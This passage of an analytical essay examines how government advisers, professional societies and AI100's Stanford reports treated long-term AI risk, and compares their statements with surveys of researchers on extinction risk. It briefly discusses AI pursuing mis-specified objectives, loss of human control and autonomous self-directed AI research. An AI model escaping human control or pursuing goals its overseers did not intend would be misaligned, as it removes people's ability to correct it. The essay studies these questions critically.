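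Some of the long-term problems were not technical. Making a cleaning robot safer, for example, does not slow a race between laboratories. Soares recommended incentives for developers to cooperate across companies and countries, to discourage such a race. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argued that long-term policy should give extra weight to certain considerations because the prospect of superintelligence has distinctive features.

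Still, the people most worried about superintelligence asked for few policy changes in 2016. Soares advised against broad regulation, as did most of the other respondents, and MIRI called the White House's recommendations on AGI "reasonable". Less than a week before the report came out, Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people worried about near-term dangers and people worried about long-term ones had more in common than they thought, since some actions would reduce both.

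The White House argument was therefore sound for regulation and for part of the technical research. It fails for work on confining self-modifying systems, because someone sure that superintelligence would never arrive would have much less reason to fund it. The council covered this gap by also recommending investment in longer-term research. People who cite the council as saying that near-term safety work is sufficient leave out that half of its recommendation.

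### JASON's advice to the Pentagon

JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, delivered a study of AI to the Department of Defense in January 2017. In a passage quoted by The Verge Today, JASON wrote that the claimed "existential threats" seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. JASON evidently agreed with them, adding that the fears did not match the fastest-moving research and came from "dire predictions about one small area", AGI.

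Journalists made this sound firmer. Motherboard's headline was *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, and ITPro's was *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*. But the passage ITPro quoted was narrower, saying that JASON saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI to match the one in AI.

JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* described AGI research as small, measured by its number of researchers and total funding. Those measures are a poor guide to danger, because general abilities might come from mainstream research that isn't labelled AGI. JASON had some reason to be cautious, since it described the success of neural networks since 2010 as "broad and unforeseen", as the Federation of American Scientists reported, and later advances could also surprise experts.

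JASON also found, somewhat at odds with its verdict, that deep neural networks fail in ways that people had little intuition for and that engineers had even less established practice for handling. It was unclear whether engineers could validate such systems in the usual way, which JASON saw as a potential obstacle to military use, especially in lethal weapons. People worried about long-term risk were making much the same complaint, that engineers could not be sure how these systems would behave.

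JASON advised the department to support a discipline of AI engineering that would deal with reliability and similar properties. It also said the department's spending on AGI "should be modest", because the area was not advancing rapidly and using AI to augment people looked more promising. This advice was about building AGI, so someone who feared AGI might well have welcomed it. JASON's main recommendations did not include research on controlling AGI.

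The study drew on a fairly narrow range of sources. Motherboard reported that all of JASON's briefings were unclassified and came largely from academics, so the Pentagon was receiving academic opinion through JASON. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told the magazine that JASON's reports do not set policy but are often influential. The department said only that it reads and carefully considers the reports, which does not show what effect this one had.

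Motherboard also quoted a stronger sceptic, Andrew Owen Martin, secretary of the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour, a British learned society. Giving his own opinion, he said AGI was "not even possible" and compared it to digging a tunnel to the moon.

Government bodies seem to have grown more confident over the next few years that AGI was distant. In 2016 NITRD wrote that there was no general consensus, but that most AI researchers thought general AI was "still decades away". By November 2019, the Congressional Research Service was telling members of Congress, in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), that experts "generally agree" it would take "many decades".

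### Britain and the European Union

On the day the White House report came out, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its own report, *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*. The committee thought it was too soon for sector-wide rules, but wanted scrutiny of AI's ethical, legal and social effects to begin at once. It proposed a standing commission on AI, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. Such a body could have taken up long-term risk later, even if it began with existing systems.

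The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a report on machine learning in April 2017. It looked only five to ten years ahead, a limit that, like the AI100 panel's, left little room for superintelligence.

In April 2018, a House of Lords committee proposed five principles for an AI code. The last was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. This rule was stricter than those in most professional codes, but it would not cover a system that acquired such power without permission.

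The European Commission's expert group on AI came closest to arguing openly about long-term risk. Its draft ethics guidelines of December 2018 had a passage on longer-term concerns, such as artificial consciousness and AGI that improves itself without supervision. The group told readers that the passage had been highly controversial among its members and asked for comments. It shortened the passage in the final guidelines of April 2019. The group still called for regular assessment of such concerns because their impact could be so large, but it moved the examples to a footnote, where it said that many people considered them unrealistic.

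## Did the statements match what AI researchers believed?

Professional bodies and government advisers often spoke for AI researchers as a whole, as AAAI did to the White House and JASON did to the Pentagon. Surveys from the period mostly support their claims about when advanced AI might arrive and how urgent safety work was, but not their claims about whether advanced AI posed a real danger.

### One question for AAAI's Fellows

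In March 2016 AAAI sent its Fellows an anonymous poll on behalf of Oren Etzioni, a member of AI100's Study Panel. Fellows are researchers whom the society honours for sustained contributions, usually over ten years or more. The poll's single question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it.

According to AI Impacts, 80 of the 193 Fellows (41%) replied. None of them expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni added the last two groups together and concluded that over 90% of the experts placed superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. But "more than 25 years" would include both someone who expected superintelligence in 2042 and the Fellow, quoted by BioEdge, who wrote: "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never."

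Dafoe and Russell objected in MIT Technology Review that a distant date does not show a lack of concern. They also pointed out that the subtitle of Etzioni's article said few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity, although he had not asked anyone about threats. Müller and Bostrom had asked about them in a questionnaire, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which they sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. One group was the 100 most cited AI researchers. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who replied from this group saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. "On balance bad" covers outcomes well short of catastrophe, so the figure doesn't show that half of them feared extinction.

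The two surveys' results on dates are largely consistent. The median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave an even chance of human-level AI by about 2040 to 2050, and respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that. Most people with those expectations would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey.

Three-quarters of the Fellows who replied expected superintelligence eventually. Dafoe and Russell remarked that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, though "inevitable" is too strong. If AI100's panel meant superintelligence when it wrote that superhuman robots were probably not even possible, only a quarter of the Fellows who replied agreed. Because 113 Fellows did not reply, the share of all Fellows who agreed could be anywhere from 10% to 69%.

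Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he stood by the poll as data. The poll is useful evidence of when respondents expected superintelligence.

### A survey that asked about disaster

A larger survey was under way when AAAI wrote to the White House that June. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted all 1,634 researchers who had papers at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2015. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 (21%) responded. The team was not neutral, since Dafoe was a member and the Future of Life Institute was one of its supporters.

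The survey concerned "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Müller and Bostrom had required only that a machine carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Even on the stricter definition, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine.

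The researchers then asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median answers were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". So at least half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more to the category that included extinction. Neither AI100's 2016 panel nor any of the professional societies estimated the probability of such an outcome.

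Respondents also read a short version of Russell's argument about wrong objectives, which includes the line "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". 11% said this was not a real problem, 19% said it was real but unimportant, and the other 70% called it at least moderately important. But 63% thought working on it was less valuable at the time than working on other problems in AI.

Nearly half of the researchers surveyed wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and about one in eight wanted a lower one. This is weaker support for Russell's programme than it seems. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the question's definition of safety research included both research on existential risk and work on making algorithms easier to interpret, so a researcher who cared only about present-day systems could have wanted more of it.

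Respondents were fairly sceptical about an intelligence explosion, as AAAI's 2008–09 panel had been. Half thought the argument for one was probably wrong, 21% gave it about an even chance of being right, and 29% thought it was probably right. But if the 5% median is accurate, doubting an intelligence explosion did not stop respondents from fearing a terrible outcome.

### How the wording moved the dates

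Grace and her colleagues randomly divided respondents into groups and asked each group, in a different way, when human-level AI would arrive. The groups gave different answers, although they should have been similar.

| What respondents were asked in 2016 | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 40 years |
| Chance of this within 40 years | 30% |
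| Chance of this within 20 years | 10% |
| Years until a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 90 years |
| Chance of this within 20 years | 0.01% |

The first two rows contradict each other, since one puts the chance within 40 years at 50% and the other at 30%. The gap between tasks and occupations is even stranger. A machine that beats people at every task can presumably do every job, so reaching that point for jobs should not take 50 years longer, and the chance of it within 20 years should not be a thousand times smaller.

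The researchers do not know what caused this. One difference is that people asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers first, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind.

The White House cited private-sector experts for the claim that general AI was decades away. That claim holds under all of these wordings as a description of the middle of opinion. The 10% chance within nine years is less robust because it comes from averaging everyone's forecasts, and a minority who expected human-level AI very soon raised the average. When respondents were asked directly about the chance within ten years, the median answer was 1%.

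Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with degrees from North America. Citation counts and seniority made little difference. AI100's panel came mostly from American institutions, so its members may well have heard later dates from their colleagues than a more international panel would have.

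### The later rounds

AI Impacts, the group behind the 2016 survey, has repeated it three times with nearly identical questions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compared the 2022 and 2023 rounds with the first.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
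| Even chance that machines can do every occupation better | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want safety research to have a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The predicted date for machines to be able to do every task barely changed in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered authors from six publication venues instead of two, but this does not explain the shift, because authors from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest.

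The median chance researchers gave to disaster was the same in 2016 and 2022, so they already considered it a real possibility before ChatGPT. Over the same period, the median chance they gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, and many more of them wanted safety research. The share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance then fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

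The later rounds also included direct questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In 2023, 47% of those asked about AI causing this in any way gave it at least a 10% chance, as did 51% of those asked only about it happening through "human inability to control" advanced AI. The second event is part of the first and so cannot be more likely, so the difference is due to chance or wording.

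One result suggests that the bodies' statements matched researchers' views. In 2023, 55% of researchers surveyed said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. AI100's panel had made much the same complaint. When researchers described the main misunderstandings in 2016, the most common answer was that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate of progress. Some blamed fiction, and others cited the idea that AI would end up in control of people or in conflict with them.

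AI Impacts has since published its 2024 round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. In a different survey, described in Sandle's (2026) *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In AI Impacts' 2023 round, only 35% had said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 39% had preferred faster progress. The change in opinion is probably real, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between their results doesn't measure its size.

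### Who answers, and what does 5% mean?

The main reason to distrust the 5% is that most people did not reply. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the figure is too high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. It reports a survey of people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event began, their median answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was between 40% and 60%, around ten times the AI researchers' median.

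Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, defended them in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions about extinction. About 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Grace's best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought about those effects only a little or hardly at all, and who therefore can't have been campaigners.

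This makes it unlikely that activists produced the result, but it is weaker evidence about researchers who found the subject silly and ignored the email. In 2023, 15% of the people contacted responded, and 58% of those respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. By a rough calculation, the median for everyone contacted would be below 5% if fewer than about 49% of the non-respondents held that view. They would need to be only slightly less worried than the respondents, so the exact median is sensitive to who responded.

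The broader finding is much more robust. Even if non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to give disaster a 5% chance, about a third of everyone contacted would still do so.

People who say 5% may also not mean it. In a study that Grace and her colleagues discuss, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace replied that someone who means one in a million would probably enter 0% or 1% on a form, and would have no reason to choose 5%. That seems right, but the answers of respondents who had hardly thought about the matter are good evidence only that they did not rule out disaster, and poor evidence of how likely it is.

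Other surveys found somewhat lower figures. In 2019 another team asked authors from the 2018 conferences the question about long-run effects, and 524 of the 2,652 people it contacted took part. The median respondent gave a 2% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, though only about 5% of those eligible took part. The same year, a panel of AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100.

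Bias could also make the survey dates too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field's potential. If so, the bodies' caution about timing was more reasonable than those dates suggest.

### What the official texts left out

The official texts fairly represented majority opinion on both timing and priorities. On priorities, most respondents in 2016 thought Russell's problem could wait while researchers did other work. A society that postponed the subject was probably doing what most of its members would have wanted.

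The bodies represented researchers' views much less well when they implied that informed people saw no real danger. JASON said most computer scientists thought claims of existential threats "at best uninformed". That fits poorly with a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers called Russell's argument at least moderately important, though computer science is a much wider field than machine learning. AAAI's reply to the White House used the phrase "false perceptions of threat". AAAI could have cited Etzioni's poll to support scepticism about dates, but the poll contained nothing about threats.

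The 2016 texts predate the results of the Grace survey, which AI Impacts began to publish that December, but Müller and Bostrom's figures had been available in a short version since 2014. By 2019, when AAAI adopted its code and published its twenty-year roadmap, the Grace paper was widely known. According to Grace, it was the 16th most discussed paper of 2017.

The omission need not have been dishonest, because a researcher can be optimistic and still see a serious chance of disaster. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If a committee member had asked one of them whether AI would turn out well, they would have said yes. The official texts included this general optimism but left out the chance of disaster, which a government deciding whether to pay for precautions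 most needed to know about.

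## What did the 2021 Stanford report change?

AI100's second Study Panel published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in September 2021. The report expressed far more worry about AI than the 2016 report had, but mostly about harm that existing systems were already doing. It gave loss of control a few sentences and did not mention the 2016 finding on threats to humankind.

### Fourteen questions

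Feedback on the first report led the Standing Committee to fund two workshops in 2019, which it chose from more than 100 proposals. One studied predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the other studied AI in caring work. According to AI100's preface, the committee wrote the new panel's task, titled "Permeating Influences of AI in Everyday Life", in the summer of 2019, after gaining more expertise in ethics and the social sciences.

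Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired the panel. It began work in autumn 2020 and could not meet in person because of the pandemic. Judging by their biographies, nine of its seventeen members came from outside computing and engineering. They included two sociologists with law degrees, two economists, a psychologist, a political scientist and the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of AI. None of the biographies mentions research on controlling very capable AI. Julie Shah was the only member who had also served on the 2016 panel.

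The panel answered fourteen questions. Two came from the workshops, and the other twelve are "standing questions" (SQs), which the committee hoped later panels would answer again every five years. Horvitz had pointed out that it takes at least two data points to show a trend.

The wording of the questions left little room for long-term risk. One question was about the "most pressing" dangers of AI, a phrase that favoured present dangers. Another was about the prospects for more general AI, but not its dangers. A panellist could answer both fully without considering what might happen if general AI arrived.

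### The dangers the panel put first

AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021) opens with loss of control. It says that as AI systems become more capable and more deeply embedded in society's infrastructure, "the implications of losing meaningful control over them become more concerning". It then mentions research on making AI less dependent on objectives that people can easily get wrong. The footnotes cite Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* and a progress report from Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The 2016 panel had cited nobody who held such worries.

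These two sentences come to about fifty words, in an answer of well over a thousand. The panel did not explain how people might lose control, how likely this was or how bad the result could be. After a sentence on machines that can "spy and even kill at scale", it turned to "subtler dangers at present". It did not formally rank these, but it devoted the rest of its answer to four of them:

- techno-solutionism, the belief that AI can cure any problem when it is only a tool;
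- the habit of treating statistical predictions as certainties, especially in policing, sentencing and hiring;
- disinformation, which could make AI a threat to democracy;
- discrimination and error in healthcare.

The evidence in the 2021 report is much more concrete than in the 2016 report. Amazon discarded a recruiting tool in 2018 because it was biased against women. An audit of another company's résumé-screening software found that the two factors the software most strongly associated with good job performance were being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse.

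The panel's best example is Optum, an algorithm for deciding which patients might benefit from extra medical care. Its designers excluded race from the data but had it use each patient's future cost as a measure of illness. Among patients with the same medical needs, care for Black patients cost $1,800 a year less on average, so the algorithm underestimated their needs.

The designers got what they asked for rather than what they wanted, and the argument for long-term risk starts from this fault. The panel had described the general problem in its opening paragraph, but it did not connect it to the Optum case. The comparison is limited because people could find the fault in Optum's formula and change it.

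Neither the summary of this answer at the front of the report nor AI100's *Conclusions* (2021) mentions loss of control. In the conclusions, the panel wrote that the field had reached an "inflection point" and that it was urgent to think about AI's risks, giving deepfakes, unaccountable algorithms and bias as examples. Anyone who read only the summaries and conclusions of the 82-page report would not have learned that the panel was concerned about loss of control.

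### Progress towards general AI

The panel said more about general AI than its predecessor had. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* defined AGI as AI with the flexibility and adaptability of human intelligence, and said that every current application was still narrow. But it described important progress on three abilities: learning without labelled examples, learning many tasks without forgetting earlier ones, and applying old skills to new situations.

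The panel's main example was the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Engineers train the model by hiding words in a text and having it predict them. After "I really enjoyed reading your", the model should learn that "book" is more likely than "coffee". The text supplies the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data. The panel called transformers promising for general AI because they also work on images and protein structures, and because a trained model needs little or no retraining for a new task.

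The panel also observed that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo could play only Go, although the method behind it was general. This distinction between a program and its method undermines the 2016 panel's argument from specialised products, but the 2021 panel used it only to explain why AlphaGo still counted as narrow AI.

The panel gave mixed signals about whether progress would continue. It noted in its answer on grand challenges that machine learning models kept improving as they got bigger and had more data. It reported in its answer on engineering methods that GPT-3, a language model from May 2020, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). That was more than ten times as many as the largest language model of three months earlier. The panel judged such growth "unsupportable" and thought the dominance of deep learning might be ending.

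The panel gave no date for AGI. It concluded that AI was very far from having human common sense, and that machines might never gain general intelligence unless engineers connected them more closely to the physical world. This is weaker than the 2016 remark that superhuman robots were probably not even possible, because engineers might manage to make that connection. In its answer, the panel did not discuss superintelligence or whether people could control general AI if they built it.

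### Alignment as an ambition

The panel discussed alignment, the task of making AI act on human values, mainly as a goal. It wrote that perhaps the most inspiring challenge was to build machines that cooperate with people and make decisions in line with "fluid and complex human values and preferences". Research tuned too closely to benchmarks, or standard tests, could lead away from this goal.

The panel thought it naive to expect engineers to build one universal set of values into a machine. Even the rule against killing has exceptions that vary between societies. An aligned system would therefore have to learn local norms and adapt as they change. It would also have to justify its actions to independent reviewers, much as a person accused of a crime answers to a court.

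This adds to Russell's proposal that machines should learn what people want, because satisfying one person's wishes can wrong someone else. But such a court works only while people can still inspect and correct the machine.

Another of the panel's grand challenges was to build an "AI Scientist" by 2050, an idea that panellist Hiroaki Kitano had published in 2016. Such a system would choose its own research goals, design experiments and make discoveries, some worthy of a Nobel Prize. If it could also do AI research, it would be the main thing needed for an intelligence explosion, but the panel mentioned no danger. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the report's conclusions, where the panel tells researchers that "complete autonomy is not the eventual goal for AI systems".

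### Beyond "robot overlord fears"

In AI100's *SQ6. How has public sentiment towards AI evolved*, the panel wrote that public understanding was "starting to move beyond Terminator and robot overlord fears". The panel thought that, for many people, worries about discrimination, inequality and jobs had overtaken those fears. The two surveys it cited were about how attitudes to AI differed between regions and social groups, and neither showed such a shift.

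The panel described this change as a more "nuanced" understanding, and mentioned the older fear only as it appears in films. It also objected to descriptions of AI as locked in a battle for dominance with humans. In its view, these hide the people who make the decisions about AI and encourage "technological determinism", the false belief that technology shapes society in ways that people can't steer. It said a minority still promoted this belief, citing a newspaper article about Musk's quest to stop an AI apocalypse by merging people with machines.

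Russell, Bostrom and the committee that wrote IEEE's chapter on superintelligence recommended research and precautions because they thought people could still affect the outcome. The charge of determinism therefore does not fit them, though it is fair against anyone who says machines will win whatever people do. The panel was right that talk of humans against machines can distract from the companies that decide what to build, but those companies might also build something they cannot control.

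### What happened to the 2016 finding

The Standing Committee had asked the panel to say what had changed since the first report and what had not. Shah led this work, which produced many comments on particular words and phrases. Stone, who now chaired the committee, told GeekWire that the new report "links closely with the 2016 report by commenting on what's changed".

The 2021 panel neither repeated nor withdrew the 2016 report's finding that AI was no imminent threat to humankind. The finding is on page 4 of the 2016 report, and the panel's five comments on that page cover deep learning, self-driving cars, healthcare, deliveries and the benefits of AI. The panel also made four comments on page 6, but none on the remark about superhuman robots. Neither claim reappears in the 2021 report's answers on dangers, general AI and public opinion, or in its summaries and conclusions.

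The 2016 panel had seen "no cause for concern" about an imminent threat, while the 2021 panel called the loss of meaningful control "more concerning". These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a danger can grow without being imminent, but the 2021 report should have explained how they fit together for readers who remembered the first.

The panel acknowledged long-term risk most clearly in a comment on another phrase, "compatible with human cognition". AI100 explained there that Russell's *Human Compatible* is about aligning powerful AI with human values, whereas the earlier authors had probably meant something more "nuts-and-bolts". It then referred to "the problem of keeping powerful AI systems under humanity's control" and suggested that the solution may begin with thinking of AI as a way to augment human intelligence rather than replace it.

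So the panel acknowledged in its report that the problem exists. Its suggestion is sensible but incomplete. People who work alongside a system have more chances to notice its mistakes, but the suggestion doesn't address companies that expect to earn more by replacing people, and it provides no way to tell whether a system built to assist people has the wrong goal.

### Open minds and regulation

The 2021 panel also gave up part of the 2016 panel's case against fear. The 2016 panel had wanted society to approach AI with an open mind, but the 2021 panel was "less sanguine about open-mindedness". It blamed an attitude of "build now, see if it helps later" for technology that hurts vulnerable people and quickly becomes so embedded in other systems that it is difficult to remove. This is a good argument for preparing early against any harm that is hard to reverse. Loss of control over AI would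 be the extreme case, but the panel applied the argument only to systems already in use.

The 2021 panel put more emphasis on the need for regulation than the 2016 panel had, though it wrote that the two reports "agree in broad strokes" that informed rules are good and uninformed ones bad. The 2016 panel had said poorly informed regulation could be a "tragic mistake", whereas the 2021 panel saw "an urgent need to slow down" technologies for care and to require approval before companies sell them. The 2021 panel also wanted governments to spend more on research and regulation, and it favoured rules that concentrate on the riskiest uses. None of its advice to governments dealt specifically with loss of control.

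| | 2016 report | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Period and place | A typical North American city up to 2030 | Mainly the present, worldwide |
| Tone | Careful deployment can avoid most harms | Many harms are "no longer hypothetical" |
| Main dangers | Unsafe hardware, public distrust, lost jobs, less human contact | Techno-solutionism, discrimination, disinformation, surveillance |
| General AI | Does not exist, and superhuman robots are probably impossible | Does not exist, but researchers are making progress towards it |
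| Loss of control | No discussion | A growing concern, in a few sentences |
| Threat to humankind | Not imminent | No comment on the 2016 finding |
| Public fear | May cause missteps and bad regulation | Is moving from film robots to social and economic harm |
| Policy | More expertise in government, fewer obstacles to research, more funding for social studies of AI | The same three recommendations, with more oversight and testing |

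### Why the report changed

The authors mostly attributed the new tone to AI's spread into daily life. Announcing the report, Brown University (2021) said advances in language processing, computer vision and pattern recognition had brought "a renewed urgency" to the study of AI's risks. The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021) reported that Littman saw public conversation shift from excitement about the technology to concern about its fair and ethical use. Steven Sloman, the panel's psychologist, told the newspaper that the main takeaway was AI's "mixed reception" in society.

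In its comments on the 2016 report, the panel gave two further reasons. Language processing, where deep learning had only been making "inroads" in 2016, had since produced some of AI's most dramatic advances, such as GPT-3. A much broader group of people also now had the expertise and motivation to discuss AI, and the panel thought it natural that they would begin by examining the present.

These causes are difficult to separate because the technology, the evidence of harm and the authors all changed together. But the committee wrote the panel's task in the summer of 2019, almost a year before GPT-3, and the task's title already referred to "Everyday Life". The decision to focus on the present therefore came before both GPT-3 and the panel. GPT-3 can better explain why the panel was more ready than its predecessor to see progress towards general AI.

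These reasons don't explain why long-term risk received so little space. A broader community could have included people who study it, and more capable language models were a reason to give it more attention. In its acknowledgements, the panel thanked Stone for negotiating "clever solutions" to its frequent differences of opinion. The brief mention of control may have been one of these compromises, but the panel did not say what its members disagreed about.

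### Reception

Etzioni, who had no part in the new report, told GeekWire that it represented "a substantial amount of work and insight". According to ActuIA, he also praised it for avoiding sensationalism. AAAI invited Littman to present AI100's report at its conference in February 2022.

Panellist Toby Walsh used the launch to criticise Australia for letting police in two states try facial recognition on people in COVID-19 quarantine, to check that they were at home. He said in Axios' *When AI breaks bad* (2021) that this had happened "without any debate", despite the known risk of bias.

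Walsh and Liz Sonenberg, a member of the Standing Committee, compared the report to those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, in The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence is now part of our everyday lives*. The comparison is flattering, because the climate panel considers outcomes many decades away and states how likely it thinks its main findings are, while AI100's panel did neither for loss of control.

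The obvious objection to the 2021 report is that the panel recognised a problem with keeping powerful AI under human control but gave governments no advice about it. The panel could reply that the committee had asked for the most pressing dangers, and that it had documented victims of biased software but no case of people losing control of a powerful system. The preface also warned that the report could not cover every aspect of AI's influence.

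That is a good defence of the panel's priorities, but the panel should still have addressed the 2016 finding, because the committee had explicitly asked what had changed since the first report. One comment on page 4 would have told readers whether the panel still agreed with it.

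## What have professional bodies and expert panels said since 2021?

Since 2021, professional societies have mostly kept writing about existing AI systems, while expert panels set up by governments have regularly discussed loss of control. Britain's computing society denied outright that AI threatens humanity. AI100's third report, *AI Goes Mainstream* (November 2026), takes the newer risks more seriously than the first two did, though its headline takeaways do not name them.

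### Two letters in the spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. In an open letter published on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation.

Two weeks later nineteen current and former AAAI leaders, including Horvitz and then-president Francesca Rossi, published their own letter, *Working Together on Our Future with AI*. They acknowledged that AI systems can make errors, give biased recommendations, threaten privacy, help bad actors and affect jobs, and they called for more research and wider collaboration on these problems. They did not ask for a pause or list loss of control among their concerns. Like Dietterich and Horvitz's 2015 article, the letter came from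 prominent AAAI leaders without a vote of the society. It was weaker on long-term risk than that article, which had called for a study of how people might lose control of AI.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it when it came out, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

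Several signatories, including Horvitz, had worked on the Stanford reports. Erik Brynjolfsson had co-written the 2016 report, and he and James Manyika of Google had both sat on the Standing Committee for the 2021 report. Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the standard textbook, also signed, and three years later he was on AI100's third panel.

The 2015 open letter was easy to sign because it did not mention extinction. The 2023 statement was almost entirely about extinction, so signing it indicated that a person thought the risk large enough to rank with nuclear war as a priority. But the statement gave no probability, date or remedy, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and opposed any pause could have signed it sincerely.

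Horvitz signed both letters within eight weeks, so the April letter's omission of extinction can't mean that all nineteen leaders thought the subject unworthy of attention. They may have included only what they could all agree on, or they may have wanted to calm a public that had just read a call for a pause. In either case, one can infer little about signatories' views from what their joint letter leaves out.

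The signatures also do not show what the panel believed in 2016. Brynjolfsson was one of its seventeen authors, and what he signed seven years later, after GPT-4, does not show even his own views in 2016.

### A denial from Britain

BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, is Britain's professional society for computing, with about 70,000 members. In July 2023 it published an open letter with more than 1,300 signatures. The signatories said AI was "not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a transformative force for good if people got the critical decisions about it right. They wanted Britain to lead in setting professional and technical standards for AI work, with a code of conduct, international collaboration and properly funded regulation.

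This is firmer than AAAI's reply to the White House or anything AAAI, ACM, IEEE or the Japanese society published between 2015 and 2019. BCS gave no argument for it in the letter. The film version of the worry appeared again when BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, told the BBC that the signatures showed that the British technology community did not believe in a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords".

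The claim is also in tension with the condition that people must make the right decisions for AI to be a force for good. The wrong decisions would presumably lead to something worse, and BCS gives no reason in the letter why that outcome could not be catastrophic. Perhaps BCS meant only that AI is not inherently a threat. Most people who worry about long-term risk would agree, and would add that one of the critical decisions is how to keep control of very capable systems.

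The number of signatures on the open letter also can't show how widely its view was shared, because people who disagree with a letter don't sign it. Even if every signatory had belonged to BCS, they would have made up less than 2% of its members. Signatures on the extinction statement have the same limitation. AI Impacts' survey later that year is better evidence than either because it went to researchers regardless of their views.

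British parliamentary committees were also divided. In August 2023 the House of Commons committee on science and technology listed an "existential challenge" as the last of twelve challenges for AI governance. It took no view on whether the danger was real, and said only that if it was possible, governance had to protect national security. In February 2024 a House of Lords committee called concerns about existential risk exaggerated, and judged that such risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten.

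The Lords committee deserves some credit for giving dates, which professional bodies hardly ever did. But it also found that there were no warning indicators for a rapid and uncontrollable escalation in AI's abilities, and called this an "intelligence blind spot". Its reassurance about the next ten years therefore has a rather weak basis.

### Rules from ACM and IEEE

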